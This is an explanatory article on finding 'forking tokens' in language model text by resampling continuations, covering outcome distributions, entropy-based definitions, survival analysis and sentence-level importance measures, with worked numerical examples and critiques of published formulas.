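# Finding forking tokens in language model text by resampling

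## What a forking token is and what resampling measures

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which is a word, a piece of a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A forking token is a token in the model's output that, if replaced with another likely token, would markedly change how the text ends. To find forking tokens by resampling, researchers cut off a finished text at some position, have the model write the rest again many times, and count how often each ending comes up. Repeating this at successive positions shows where the ending became settled and, sometimes, which single token settled it.

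*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024), by Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues, gives a small example. A user asks who the current British head of state is, and the model starts its answer with "The current year is". The model will probably name Queen Elizabeth, who died in 2022, if the next token is 2021, and King Charles if it is 2024.

### How a model samples a text

At each step, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into the next-token distribution by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the sum of the results. The software then picks one token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again, repeating until it reaches a stop token or a length limit, as *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token. Sampling draws a token at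 random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a different text on each run.

Two settings reshape the distribution before the draw. Temperature, $T$, divides the scores $z_i$:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) illustrates this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose scores are 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At $T = 1$ their probabilities are about 0.64, 0.20, 0.14 and 0.02. At $T = 0.5$ the top token's probability rises to 0.87, and at $T = 2$ it falls to 0.45 while the last token's rises to 0.08. As $T$ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding.

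At any positive temperature, however, every token can still be drawn. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if implausible tokens hold 3% of the probability at each step, a text of 500 tokens will almost certainly contain at least one. Top-p sampling, which *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) introduced as nucleus sampling, addresses this by keeping only the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. It then rescales their probabilities and draws from that set. In the four-token example at $T = 1$, a top-p of 0.9 keeps three tokens and discards the fourth.

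Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. "The current year is 2021" is one such step. A longer chain puts more sampled tokens between the question and the answer, and any of them might affect the answer.

### Outcome distributions

Resampling starts from one generated text, the base path. The model samples a continuation, or rollout, from some prefix of the base path through to the end of the text. The outcome is whatever the researcher records about a finished text. For a question with a definite answer, this is usually the answer. For a story, it could be which of two endings the model wrote, or a numerical representation of the story's meaning.

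Let $x_{<t}$ be the base path up to but not including position $t$, and let $w$ be a token that could come next. Write $o_{t,w}$ for the probability of each outcome once $w$ stands at position $t$. Averaging over the possible next tokens gives the outcome distribution at that position:

$$o_t = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\; o_{t,w}$$

Both quantities are properties of the model that nobody can observe directly, so researchers estimate them from continuations. The series $o_1, o_2, o_3, \dots$ along the base path is the resampling map.

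For example, suppose that after "The current year is" the model gives 2021 a probability of 0.6 and 2024 a probability of 0.4. Suppose 95% of continuations after 2021 name Queen Elizabeth, while 5% of those after 2024 name her and the other 95% name King Charles. Just before the year, the probability of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59. If the base path takes 2021, that probability jumps to 0.95 in one step. By the time the text reads "The current British head of state is Queen", it is almost 1.

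Measuring the model's confidence in the usual way, from the probabilities of the answer tokens, gives near certainty. This is the probability of the name *given that the text has already put the year at 2021*. The real uncertainty was about the year, and it was resolved long before the answer began. Bigelow and colleagues found such a gap in one text from GPT-3.5, where confidence was about 100% at the last token and about 40% at the first. Sampling many complete answers from the start would show that the model can reach different answers, but not where in the text the answer gets settled.

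A map also depends on the decoding settings, because an outcome distribution is specific to a model, its prompt and its sampling settings. Suppose 2021 had a probability of 0.95 and 2024 had 0.05. With a top-p of 0.9, only 2021 could be sampled, so no continuation would take the 2024 branch. *Forking Fast* (Bigelow, Zur and colleagues, 2026) sampled its continuations at temperature 1.0, while *Cliff Tokens* (Ko, Lee and colleagues, 2026) generated its base paths at the temperatures each developer recommends, from 0.6 for Llama models to 1.0 for Gemma.

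### The Forking Tokens Hypothesis

In a 2024 paper, Bigelow and colleagues hypothesized that replacing a single token with a probable alternative can greatly change the outcome of the text that follows. They called this the Forking Tokens Hypothesis.

The hypothesis concerns probable tokens, meaning those the model might well have produced by itself, such as "hotel" or "spaceship" after "Billy woke up in a ...". Forcing in an improbable word like "coconut" would also derail the story, but it would reveal little about how the model normally behaves. The experiments used a probability of 5% as the cut-off for an alternative.

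It also claims only that forks exist, not that they are common. The same authors expected that swapping one likely token for another would usually change only the surface of a text. That expectation is hard to square with a remark in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that one implausible token "derails everything that follows" because the model conditions on it. Conditioning makes derailment possible but not inevitable. Ko and colleagues describe a solution to a competition problem in which the chance of a correct answer fell to 0.16, then recovered to 0.80 after the model wrote "But wait" and reworked its arithmetic.

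A fork at 2021/2024 is unsurprising because the answer clearly depends on the year. More interestingly, the hypothesis allows that forks may also occur at tokens that carry no relevant content. In the head-of-state example, Bigelow and colleagues mark a choice between "that" and "who" as a possible fork. Perhaps "Billy woke up in a" tends to lead to a holiday story and "Billy woke up in the" to science fiction. In the researchers' view, such forks would suggest that the ending isn't fixed in advance and is in effect determined as the model generates each token. They note that a person who says "hole" by mistake for "hotel" is unlikely to change the story to fit the slip, whereas a language model might.

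*The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) contains an example of what looks like a forking token. A small Llama model, solving a word problem, put a comma after "There are 4 friends" and then left the birthday host out of the count. After an adjustment to its internal activations, the model wrote "invited" instead of the comma and reached the right answer. The example suggests that the token mattered, but it doesn't isolate the token's effect, because the two texts come from differently adjusted versions of the model. The paper presents its cases as illustrations rather than causal analysis.

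### Two meanings of one name

In June 2025 the term acquired a second meaning. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, were studying reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a form of training in which a program checks the model's final answers and rewards correct ones. They applied the name "forking tokens" to tokens with high entropy. Token entropy is the Shannon entropy of the next-token distribution at position $t$:

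$$H_t = -\sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t}) \,\ln p(w \mid x_{<t})$$

Entropy is measured in nats when it is calculated with the natural logarithm. It is 0 when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens share it equally. Wang and colleagues point out that entropy is a property of the position, not of the token that appears there, so the same word can appear where entropy is high in one sentence and where it is almost zero in the next. They set the threshold for a forking token at 0.672 nats, which the top fifth of tokens in their sample exceeded.

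Entropy is appealing because it takes almost no extra computation once the model has produced the next-token distribution, while a resampling map requires many continuations at every position. But entropy doesn't measure whether the choice of token changes the outcome. In *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, Pang, Cao and Luo (2025) give the example that a model may split its probability between "company" and "company's", which raises the entropy but doesn't affect the answer. They return to a definition based on outcomes, in which a position counts as a fork if, for at least one substitute token, the share of continuations that end in a different answer exceeds a threshold. When they applied this to a task on matching figures in company reports, one of the forks was a choice between 2024 and 2023, which is similar to the head-of-state case. However, their procedure tests only the positions with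 the highest entropy, so it can discard false forks but cannot find forks where entropy is low.

Other studies support this conclusion, with some caveats. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens serve to plan the reasoning, and that many only vary the phrasing. This is evidence about the tokens' role rather than their effect, since a token inside a calculation may decide the answer without planning anything. *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026) gives more direct evidence. In one worked example, a selector chose ten places to branch a mathematical solution by looking for stretches where the sampled tokens were improbable, a measure closely related to entropy. Six of the ten were at points where every continuation already ended in the correct answer. This is a single solution, chosen as an illustration,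 but it shows how a selector can pick places where branching doesn't change the answer.

From here on, *forking token* has the outcome-based meaning used by Bigelow and colleagues, and *high-entropy token* means a token picked for its entropy alone. Using one term for both would assume that high-entropy tokens tend to decide outcomes, which has to be tested by experiment.

### Three different questions

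Even when a forking token is defined by outcomes, three properties of a position in a text are easy to confuse. The first is how much the outcome distribution changes when the base path takes its next token. The second is how different the outcomes would be if another probable token stood there instead. The third is how evenly the model spreads its probability over the candidate tokens, which entropy measures.

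The head-of-state example gives a number for each. The table measures the difference between outcome distributions by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no outcomes. The probabilities are again invented, and as before, 95% of continuations name the monarch who matches the year.

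| Choice in the text | Token on the base path | Movement along the path | Effect of the exchange | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 (0.60) or 2024 (0.40) | 2021 | 0.36 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| 2021 (0.95) or 2024 (0.05) | 2021 | 0.045 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| 2021 (0.95) or 2024 (0.05) | 2024 | 0.855 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| "current" (0.50) or "present" (0.50) | "current" | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |

Entropy is highest in the row where the choice of token doesn't affect the outcome. The two middle rows describe the same fork. If the base path takes the common token, $o_t$ barely changes, and someone who looked only for jumps would miss the fork. If the base path takes the rare token, $o_t$ makes the largest jump in the table. Bigelow and colleagues ran two analyses because a fork at a token that the base path did not take may cause no lasting change in $o_t$. One analysis looks for abrupt changes in $o_t$,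 and the other compares $o_{t,w}$ across alternative tokens.

With two candidates, the movement along the path equals the effect of the exchange multiplied by the probability of the token the path did not take. With more candidates, the movement is at most the total probability of the tokens not taken. A token that the model picks with 99% probability can therefore shift the true outcome distribution by at most 0.01, even if the alternatives would lead to very different outcomes.

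That limit applies to reports of large shifts at tokens the model was nearly certain to write. Ko and colleagues define a cliff token as one after which the estimated chance of a correct answer drops by more than a noise-adjusted threshold, which is never below 0.18 in their set-up. For Qwen3-8B, 47.9% of the cliff tokens they found had a probability above 0.99. If the continuations come from the same distribution as the probabilities, the choice of those tokens cannot have caused drops that large. The first explanation to consider is sampling noise in the estimates.

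*CreditFilter* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction. *Fork probability* is the chance that two independent draws of the next token differ, and computing it requires only the softmax output. *Fork consequence* measures how far apart the two tokens' chances of success are when the draws differ, and estimating it requires sampling continuations.

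## Building a map token by token

Bigelow and colleagues devised a procedure called Forking Paths Analysis to estimate the outcome distributions $o_t$ (at a position) and $o_{t,w}$ (after a particular token). The researcher only needs to be able to make the model continue a given text and see its next-token probabilities, and doesn't need access to its weights.

### From a prompt to a distribution

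The model first answers the prompt once, which gives the base path. At every position, the researcher records the most probable tokens, chosen or not, and their probabilities. Bigelow and colleagues kept at most ten tokens per position, each with a probability of at least 5%. For each of these tokens, they gave the model the prompt, the base path up to that position and the token, and had it write 30 continuations. The base path's own token needs continuations too, because the other tokens are compared with it.

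A second language model then reads each finished text and states its final answer, and a short program turns this into a label such as "B" or "21". Let $R(x)$ be a list with one entry per possible outcome, which contains 1 for the outcome that text $x$ reached and 0 for all others. Averaging these lists over the $S$ continuations gives the share of each outcome after token $w$, and averaging over tokens gives the distribution at the position:

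$$\hat o_{t,w} = \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} R\big(x_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t}\big) \qquad\qquad \hat o_t = \sum_w \tilde p_w\, \hat o_{t,w}$$

Here $x^{(s)}_{>t}$ is the $s$-th continuation, and $\tilde p_w$ is the probability of token $w$, rescaled so that the probabilities of the kept tokens add up to 1.

This example returns to the head-of-state question, with invented numbers. After "The current year is", three tokens pass the 5% cut-off, and the remaining 4% of the probability is spread over less likely tokens.

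| Next token | Probability | Rescaled | "Queen Elizabeth" | "King Charles" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 0.54 | 0.5625 | 27 of 30 | 3 of 30 |
| 2024 | 0.36 | 0.375 | 3 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| 2022 | 0.06 | 0.0625 | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |

The estimated probability of "Queen Elizabeth" is 0.90 after "2021", 0.10 after "2024" and 0.50 after "2022". The weighted average for the position is 0.5625 × 0.90 + 0.375 × 0.10 + 0.0625 × 0.50 = 0.575.

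The calculation ignores the 4% that went to other tokens. This can move the estimate at most 0.04 from the true distribution in total variation distance, even if all of those tokens lead to the opposite answer. The error can be much larger when the model is naming a new character in a story and could pick any of a hundred names, because most of the probability may then lie on tokens below the cut-off.

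The researcher can also use these estimates to check the set-up. If the base path takes 2021, then $o_{t,w}$ for 2021 and $o_{t+1}$ are the same distribution, since both describe what happens once the text reads "The current year is 2021". The researcher estimates each from separate continuations, so if the two estimates differ by more than sampling noise can explain, something in the set-up is wrong.

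### Counting each continuation once

The preprint contains a different formula for the distribution after a token:

$$o_{t,w} = \sum_s p\big(x^{(s)}_{>t} \mid x_{<t}, w\big)\; R\big(x_{<t},\, w,\, x^{(s)}_{>t}\big)$$

This is correct if the sum runs over every text the model could write, because the sum is then the expected value by definition. But if it runs over 30 sampled texts, the formula counts probability twice, because the model already writes probable continuations more often and the formula multiplies each one by its probability again. The version that Bigelow and colleagues published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, has the same formula. Its text also describes the histograms as "weighted by the sample probability", so this isn't just a notation error.

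A literal reading could reverse which answer looks more likely. Suppose that two thirds of the model's probability goes to about 667 texts that answer A, each with a probability of 0.001. The remaining third goes to about 33 texts that answer B, each with a probability of 0.01, perhaps because they share a stock phrasing. Of 30 sampled continuations, about 20 will answer A and 10 will answer B, which is already the right proportion. Weighting each continuation again by its probability gives A a total of 20 × 0.001 = 0.02 and B a total of 10 × 0.01 = 0.10, so the estimated probability of A falls from 67% to 17%.

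Short continuations would also get more weight. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a 50-token continuation is nearly 200 times as probable as a 100-token one, so one short continuation could outweigh 29 long ones.

The published maps probably don't have this problem. Their distributions hardly change over long stretches, whereas estimates that depended on one or two texts per token would jump from one position to the next. For two example questions, Bigelow and colleagues also compared the start of the map with a histogram of 300 complete answers, and they matched, which is reassuring if the histogram was a plain count. *Forking Fast*, the 2026 follow-up, again describes the weighting in words, but its formula for the sampling error gives every continuation equal weight, and the measured errors fit that formula closely. Anyone implementing the method should count each sampled continuation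 once.

### Choices that affect the map

Greedy decoding gives a base path that other researchers can reproduce, and Bigelow and colleagues used it in both papers. But a greedy path never contains the large jumps that occur when a model samples a rare token. A researcher who wants to know why a particular answer went wrong has to use that answer as the base path. The model probably sampled that answer, so some of its tokens may have a probability below 5%. The researcher should keep these as candidates anyway, or the map will leave out the tokens most likely to explain the error.

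The token probabilities and the continuations should come from the same sampling settings. At temperature 1.0, as in *Forking Fast*, the model's own probabilities apply unchanged. If someone sampled continuations at temperature 0.6 but weighted the candidate tokens by their unadjusted probabilities, the resulting $o_t$ would describe neither setting. The length limit also affects $o_t$. Bigelow and colleagues allowed at most 400 tokens per continuation for a Llama model and 1,536 for a DeepSeek reasoning model. A continuation that reaches the limit before giving an answer would have to count as "Other", so a token that only makes the reasoning longer could look like a fork.

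The method of extracting answers can produce false forks too. For the 2024 study, Bigelow and colleagues extracted the answers with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which cost less than a twentieth as much per token as GPT-3.5. Python functions tidied Gemini's replies so that, for example, "1" and "1.0" counted as the same number. Any answer that the functions could not parse, or that was not among the six most probable, became "Other". The function for numerical answers keeps the first number it finds, so if Gemini replied "15 + 12 = 27", it would record 15 instead of 27.

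Free-text answers were harder to label. In HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the extraction sometimes gave separate labels to answers that differed only in wording. The shares of these labels still changed along the text in stable patterns, so a token that only makes "the actress Robin Tunney" more likely than "Robin Tunney" would look like a fork, although the answer is the same. It therefore helps to read some of the continuations on both sides of a fork before drawing conclusions from it.

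Finally, the method depends on what the model's provider makes available. In 2024 the interfaces of OpenAI and TogetherAI returned token probabilities, and researchers who run an open-weight model such as Llama can read them directly. Without these probabilities, researchers can still easily estimate $o_t$ by sampling continuations from $x_{<t}$ without forcing any token, because the model then picks each next token in proportion to its probability. Sorting these continuations by their first token gives a rough $o_{t,w}$ for common tokens, but a token with a probability of 5% will appear only once or twice in 30 continuations. With or without token probabilities, the interface has to accept an unfinished answer and continue it.

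### The study of GPT-3.5

Bigelow and colleagues tested their hypothesis on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model from 2023. That model is now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. They used seven tasks, with about 30 items from each, and told the model to think step by step on every task except the stories. Mapping a single base path took about a million tokens because it required so many continuations. A path of 150 tokens with two candidates at each position, for example, would require 9,000. Each map cost roughly two dollars, and the whole study cost about 500 dollars.

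They counted an item as having a change point if a statistical model of the series $o_1, o_2, o_3, \dots$ assigned at least 90% probability to one or more abrupt shifts.

| Task | What the model had to do | Items with a change point |
|---|---|---|
| LastLetter | Join the last letters of four names | 63% |
| MMLU | Answer multiple-choice exam questions | 43% |
| HotpotQA | Combine several facts to answer a question | 32% |
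| AQuA | Solve multiple-choice maths problems | 30% |
| GSM8k | Solve maths word problems | 27% |
| StoryCloze | Write a short story with one of two given endings | 7% |
| CoinFlip | Keep track of whether a coin is heads up | 0% |

These samples are small. For GSM8k, 27% is about 8 of 30 items, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 14% to 44%. The interval for MMLU, roughly 27% to 61%, overlaps with it, so the study doesn't establish that forks are more common in exam questions than in word problems.

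The meaning of a change point also varied by task. In LastLetter, the outcome often stayed uncertain until the model spelled out the final answer, so the high figure partly reflects that the model had to choose the letters at some point, rather than an earlier decision that went unnoticed. In HotpotQA, GSM8k and AQuA, most change points fell in the middle of the text, where an intermediate step could have settled the answer. In CoinFlip, which was easy for GPT-3.5, the outcome was mostly fixed from the beginning. In StoryCloze, the distribution often drifted gradually from one ending to the other, so evidently an outcome can become settled without any single token deciding it.

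#### Mia Sara and Robin Tunney

One HotpotQA question required the model to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The correct answer, Robin Tunney, was the most probable outcome for the first part of the text. At token 34 the model wrote "Mia", the beginning of "Mia Sara", and the outcome distribution collapsed onto that name. Mia Sara was born on June 19, but in 1967. When the researchers put "Robin" there instead, the continuations led to completely different outcomes.

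The model then made a second false statement, that Mia Sara had appeared in the film. The map shows that the outcome was already settled by then, which a reader might not be able to tell from the answer alone.

The case also shows how greedy decoding can miss the model's most probable answer, because in this text the most probable next token led away from that answer. Taking the most common of 300 sampled answers would have given Robin Tunney.

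#### The open parenthesis

In a GSM8k problem about energy consumption, the map had two change points, both at opening parentheses that introduced unnecessary details, such as the unit "(kWh)". The second came after the words "weekly consumption". The most probable final answer was 3,528 if the next token was "(" and 504 if it was "by". Both answers are wrong, and the correct one, 21, was the most probable at the start but disappeared from the distribution partway through the text.

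504 is 24 × 21, and 3,528 is 7 × 504, so perhaps the branches differ in whether the model multiplies by the hours in a day and the days in a week. That would make the error ordinary, but it wouldn't explain why a bracket makes the extra multiplication more likely. Bigelow and colleagues don't explain this case.

In their abstract on the ICLR conference page, Bigelow and colleagues mention another surprising fork, where the model wrote a space instead of a colon. *The Direction of Ignorance* describes similar cases in a Llama model. In one, a continuation that began with a full stop left out ten copies of a manuscript. In another, a solution that started with "The" rather than "Each" later omitted a 24-week period. Like the comma after "There are 4 friends", these examples don't isolate the token's effect. That would require forcing each token into the same text and sampling many continuations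 from the unmodified model.

Other forks are unsurprising. In a physics question from MMLU, the correct acceleration was 8.9 m/s², and the formula the model had just written also evaluates to 8.9. But the model wrote 9.8, the familiar value for gravity at the Earth's surface. The token "9" had a probability of 54% and "8" had 29%. The map showed an uncertain outcome until this token and a settled one after it, because the model had just stated its answer.

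Rare tokens can't explain the change points either. Bigelow and colleagues found only a slight positive correlation between the probability of each base-path token and the probability of a change point at that position. This is partly because they used greedy paths, which contain the most probable token at every position.

### The chance of passing every fork

Bigelow and colleagues used survival analysis to account for forks at tokens that the base path did not take. Survival analysis is a branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. *Introduction to Survival Analysis* gives the examples of a death in a clinical trial and the failure of a device. In a language model's text, the event is sampling a token that would greatly change the outcome distribution.

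The hazard $h(t)$ is the probability of that event at position $t$. If $w^*$ is the token on the base path, then

$$h(t) = \sum_w p(w \mid x_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}\big[\,d(o_{t,w},\, o_{t,w^*}) > \varepsilon\,\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the distance $d$ between the two outcome distributions exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, and 0 otherwise. Bigelow and colleagues used Euclidean distance and a threshold of 0.6. With two possible outcomes, the distance exceeds this threshold when each outcome's probability changes by more than about 42 percentage points.

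In the worked example, suppose the base path takes 2021. The distance between the outcome distributions for 2021 and 2024 is 1.13, so 2024 counts as a fork. The distance for 2022 is 0.57, just below the threshold, so it does not count. The hazard is therefore 0.36, the probability of 2024.

The survival function $S(t)$ is meant to be the probability that the path gets as far as position $t$ without any such event. (This $S$ is unrelated to the number of continuations.) A path survives two positions if it survives the first and then the second, so the standard formula multiplies the chances of survival:

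$$S(t) = \prod_{t'=1}^{t}\big(1 - h(t')\big)$$

The preprint and the ICLR version by Bigelow and colleagues instead give $S(t) = 1 - \prod h(t')$. That expression is the probability that *at least one* position passes without an event, which is almost always close to 1. With a hazard of 5% at each of 20 positions, the standard formula gives a survival rate of 0.36, while the printed one gives a rate indistinguishable from 1. The printed expression also can't decrease as the text gets longer. But the published curves fall gradually, drop sharply at tokens with large hazards and end below 30% in all three examples. Only the standard formula can produce such curves, so the researchers almost certainly used it.

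By this measure, forks were common. The average survival rate at the end of the text was 0.13 for MMLU, 0.18 for GSM8k, 0.20 for CoinFlip, 0.26 for HotpotQA, 0.27 for StoryCloze, 0.30 for LastLetter and 0.33 for AQuA. Bigelow and colleagues conclude that a major shift may be likely during text generation, which would make uncertainty estimates from a single sample unstable.

Survival depends on length. With a hazard of 1% at each position, it is 0.37 after 100 tokens and 0.13 after 200, so a task with longer answers will score lower even if its forks are no more frequent. $S(t)$ is also not the probability that a second run would give the same answer. A text that leaves the path at a fork can still end up with the original answer, as 3 of the 30 continuations after 2024 did in the example. And a text that takes a harmless alternative token has its own forks later on, which the calculation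 doesn't cover.

The result for CoinFlip is also hard to reconcile with its maps. For survival to fall to 0.20, a path would have to pass about 31 forks with a hazard of 5% each, in texts of roughly a hundred tokens. Because $o_t$ also averages over the alternative tokens, each of these forks would lower the probability of the usual answer by at least 2 percentage points just before it, and a map with so many forks shouldn't look static. Errors in the estimates or in the extracted answers may have inflated the hazards.

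Across all items, Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between the number of change points and the final survival rate. They take this to mean the two analyses find different forks. That is plausible, since survival analysis was meant to find the forks that the other method misses. But a survival rate made up largely of errors would also show no correlation.

### Outcomes for open-ended text

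A story or a piece of advice has no final answer to extract. One solution is to restrict the ending, as in StoryCloze, where the model had to finish its five-sentence story with one of two given sentences. Another, which Bigelow and colleagues suggested but did not test, is to let $R(x)$ be an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the meaning of the text. The formulas stay the same, and $o_t$ becomes the average embedding of the continuations. But an embedding can also reflect irrelevant differences, such as tone or the names of the characters.

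In *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs*, Rios-Sialer (2026) has the researcher state in advance which differences matter. Each difference becomes a question about the finished text, which a judge model answers with a score between 0 and 1. $R(x)$ is the list of these scores, and their average over continuations replaces the outcome distribution.

In the main experiment, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote very short love stories about a nurse. Some stories had to begin with "At the altar, the nurse and", and others with the same words followed by "her partner" or "his partner". Rios-Sialer collected 201 stories for each opening. Three judge models (Claude Opus, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) classified the nurse as male or female and the couple as different-sex or same-sex.

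| Opening | Male nurse | Female nurse | Different-sex couple | Same-sex couple | Forking magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At the altar, the nurse and" | 0.023 | 0.917 | 0.949 | 0.033 | |
| … "her partner" | 0.007 | 0.992 | 0.992 | 0.007 | 0.009 |
| … "his partner" | 0.867 | 0.116 | 0.683 | 0.199 | 1.459 |

The forking magnitude in the last column measures how far the scores move when the text gets longer. The published values match a KL divergence of the scores after the step from the scores before it. To reproduce them, one adds 0.01 to every score, which avoids division by zero, and rescales each list to add up to 1. If $p_i$ are the resulting values before the step and $q_i$ those after it, the magnitude is

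$$\Delta = \sum_i q_i \ln\frac{q_i}{p_i}$$

"Her partner" hardly changes the stories, since the model was going to write about a woman anyway, but "his partner" changes them a great deal. Part of this change is trivial, because the judges read the whole story and could label the nurse as male from the word "his" alone. The rise in same-sex couples from 3% to 20% is more informative, since nothing in the opening specifies the partner's sex. The roughly 12% of stories in which the nurse was still female are also informative. In some of them, the model introduced a man as the main character and made the nurse a woman he had met.

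Rios-Sialer also applies the measure step by step to an invented example. A model asked whether to text someone from a bad relationship might answer "don't", "block him" or "don't block him". After "don't", 88% of the probability leads to healthy advice, 10.5% to toxic advice and 1.5% to gibberish. If the next token is "block", these figures become 20%, 70% and 10%, which gives a magnitude of 1.12. The continuation "your healing" then makes the advice healthy again, with a magnitude of 1.48.

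The measure has two weaknesses that don't affect maps of final answers. First, the scores are rescaled to add up to 1, so a change that affects all of them in proportion disappears. If two scores both fall from 0.9 to 0.1, the magnitude is zero, even though the stories have changed completely. This is less of a problem when the questions come in opposing pairs, such as male and female. Second, a judge's mistakes become part of the outcome, and sampling more continuations won't average out a consistent mistake.

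The nurse experiment also tested openings that Rios-Sialer wrote by hand. The experiment shows that changing "her" to "his" would have a large effect on the story, but not how often the model would write "his" there by itself. Finding that out would require the token's probability or a sample of continuations from "the nurse and".

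## Resampling whole sentences and choosing a measure of importance

Mapping a long chain of thought token by token usually takes too much computation to be practical. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) examined texts with an average of 4,208 tokens in 144 sentences. With 100 continuations from every position, mapping one such text takes about 14,400 continuations sentence by sentence, or about 420,000 token by token. If a continuation adds 2,000 tokens on average, the model has to write roughly 30 million tokens to map the sentences and 840 million to map the tokens.

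Researchers therefore usually cut reasoning texts at sentence boundaries, which changes the comparison as well as the amount of computation. A researcher can force each of a token's few probable alternatives into the text, but a sentence has countless alternatives, many of which mean the same thing, so it is less obvious what the text "without" a given sentence would be. Different answers lead to different measures of importance, which can rank the same sentences in opposite orders.

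### Sentences as the unit

Resampling sentences has advantages besides requiring less computation. Bogdan and colleagues point out that a sentence is more coherent than a token and often matches what a language model would identify as one reasoning step, while a paragraph is more likely to mix several steps. In an online discussion of the paper, Bogdan and Macar added that sentences can be compared by category, such as planning or calculating, which wouldn't be possible with tokens. They also had some informal results suggesting that attention from later text is similar across tokens within the same sentence.

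In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) split texts at blank lines rather than at sentence boundaries, so a step can be a single remark or a block of algebra.

A sentence-level map gives the outcome distribution only at sentence boundaries. The change across a sentence is the sum of the changes at its tokens, so you can't tell from a large change which token caused it. Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out, so a sentence like "It is 2024, or rather 2021" could contain two forks and leave the distribution unchanged.

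An informal token-by-token map of a Qwen3 reasoning model illustrates the detail lost by resampling whole sentences. The model was answering an anatomy question, and its chance of being correct was about 30% until it wrote that one structure lay "anterior and lateral" to a muscle. The token "anterior" had a probability of only 14%, but after it appeared, the chance of a correct answer rose to about 80%. If these figures are right, responses with a different token at that point were correct only about 22% of the time. A sentence-level map would show the rise but not that it came from this one word.

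In another text from the same model, the chance rose from about 30% to between 80% and 100% when the model wrote "Option H", although it had generated little reasoning about the problem by then. Both examples are hand-picked and use 20 continuations per position. They show what a fork inside a sentence can look like, but not how often such forks occur.

After finding a sentence with a large effect, a researcher can map its tokens separately. This will still miss forks whose effects cancelled out, but it takes far less compute than mapping every token in the text.

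### Four measures on one example

Suppose that a model is answering the head-of-state question and its chain of thought contains these two sentences:

1. "I should check whether the monarch has changed recently."
2. "Elizabeth II died in 2022."

The model then answers "King Charles", which is correct. The table gives invented results for 100 continuations from each point. In the last column, the researcher made the model answer at once, without further reasoning. All other answers are "Queen Elizabeth".

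| Where the text stops | "King Charles" after free continuation | "King Charles" when forced to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before sentence 1 | 50 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Between the two sentences | 95 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| After sentence 2 | 97 of 100 | 97 of 100 |

Three of the measures use KL divergence, as Rios-Sialer's forking magnitude does, but with the two distributions in the opposite order:

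$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_y P(y)\,\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

Here $y$ runs over the possible outcomes, $P$ is the distribution without the sentence, and $Q$ is the distribution with it. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and has no upper limit.

#### Forced-answer importance

To force an answer, the researcher cuts off the text and appends something like "Therefore, the final answer is", so that the model has to finish that phrase. Let $f_i$ be the distribution of forced answers just before sentence $S_i$, and $f_{i+1}$ the distribution just after it. Then

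$$I_{\text{forced}}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(f_i \,\|\, f_{i+1})$$

Sentence 1 scores 0, because the forced answers are the same before and after it. Sentence 2 scores 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.97) + 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.03) = 2.31.

The measure takes little compute, since each forced answer is only a few tokens long, and it shows what the model could answer at that point. But it misses decisions that improve the answer only later in the text. Sentence 1 leads the model to look for the fact it needs, and a forced answer cuts the text off before the model gets there. Bogdan and colleagues make the related objection that if the model reliably writes some necessary sentence late in the text, forced answers will be poor everywhere before it, and the measure will miss the importance of the earlier steps.

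#### Resampling importance

The second measure lets the model finish its reasoning. With $o_i$ for the outcome distribution just before $S_i$ and $o_{i+1}$ for the one just after it,

$$I_{\text{resampling}}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(o_i \,\|\, o_{i+1})$$

For sentence 1, this gives 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.95) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.05) = 0.83. For sentence 2, it gives 0.006, so the order has reversed. Once the model starts checking for a change of monarch, it will almost always recall that Elizabeth II has died, so writing that down adds very little.

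KL divergence measures the size of a change, but not whether it is for better or worse. A sentence that raised the chance of "King Charles" from 50% to 95% and one that lowered it from 50% to 5% would both score 0.83. Du and colleagues also object that shifts between irrelevant answers can inflate the score. Suppose the correct answer stays at 50%, while one wrong answer falls from 40% to 10% and another rises from 10% to 40%. The score is 0.42, although the chance of a correct answer hasn't changed. But this shift would be relevant to anyone trying to explain why the model gave the second wrong answer.

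The formula also divides by zero, making the score infinite, if an answer occurs before the sentence but never after it. This will happen at the sentences that settle an outcome. Adding a small number to every count prevents this, as it does for Rios-Sialer's scores, but the score then depends on the number chosen. If "King Charles" went from 50 of 100 answers to all 100, adding 1 to each count would give a score of 1.6, and adding 0.01 would give 3.9.

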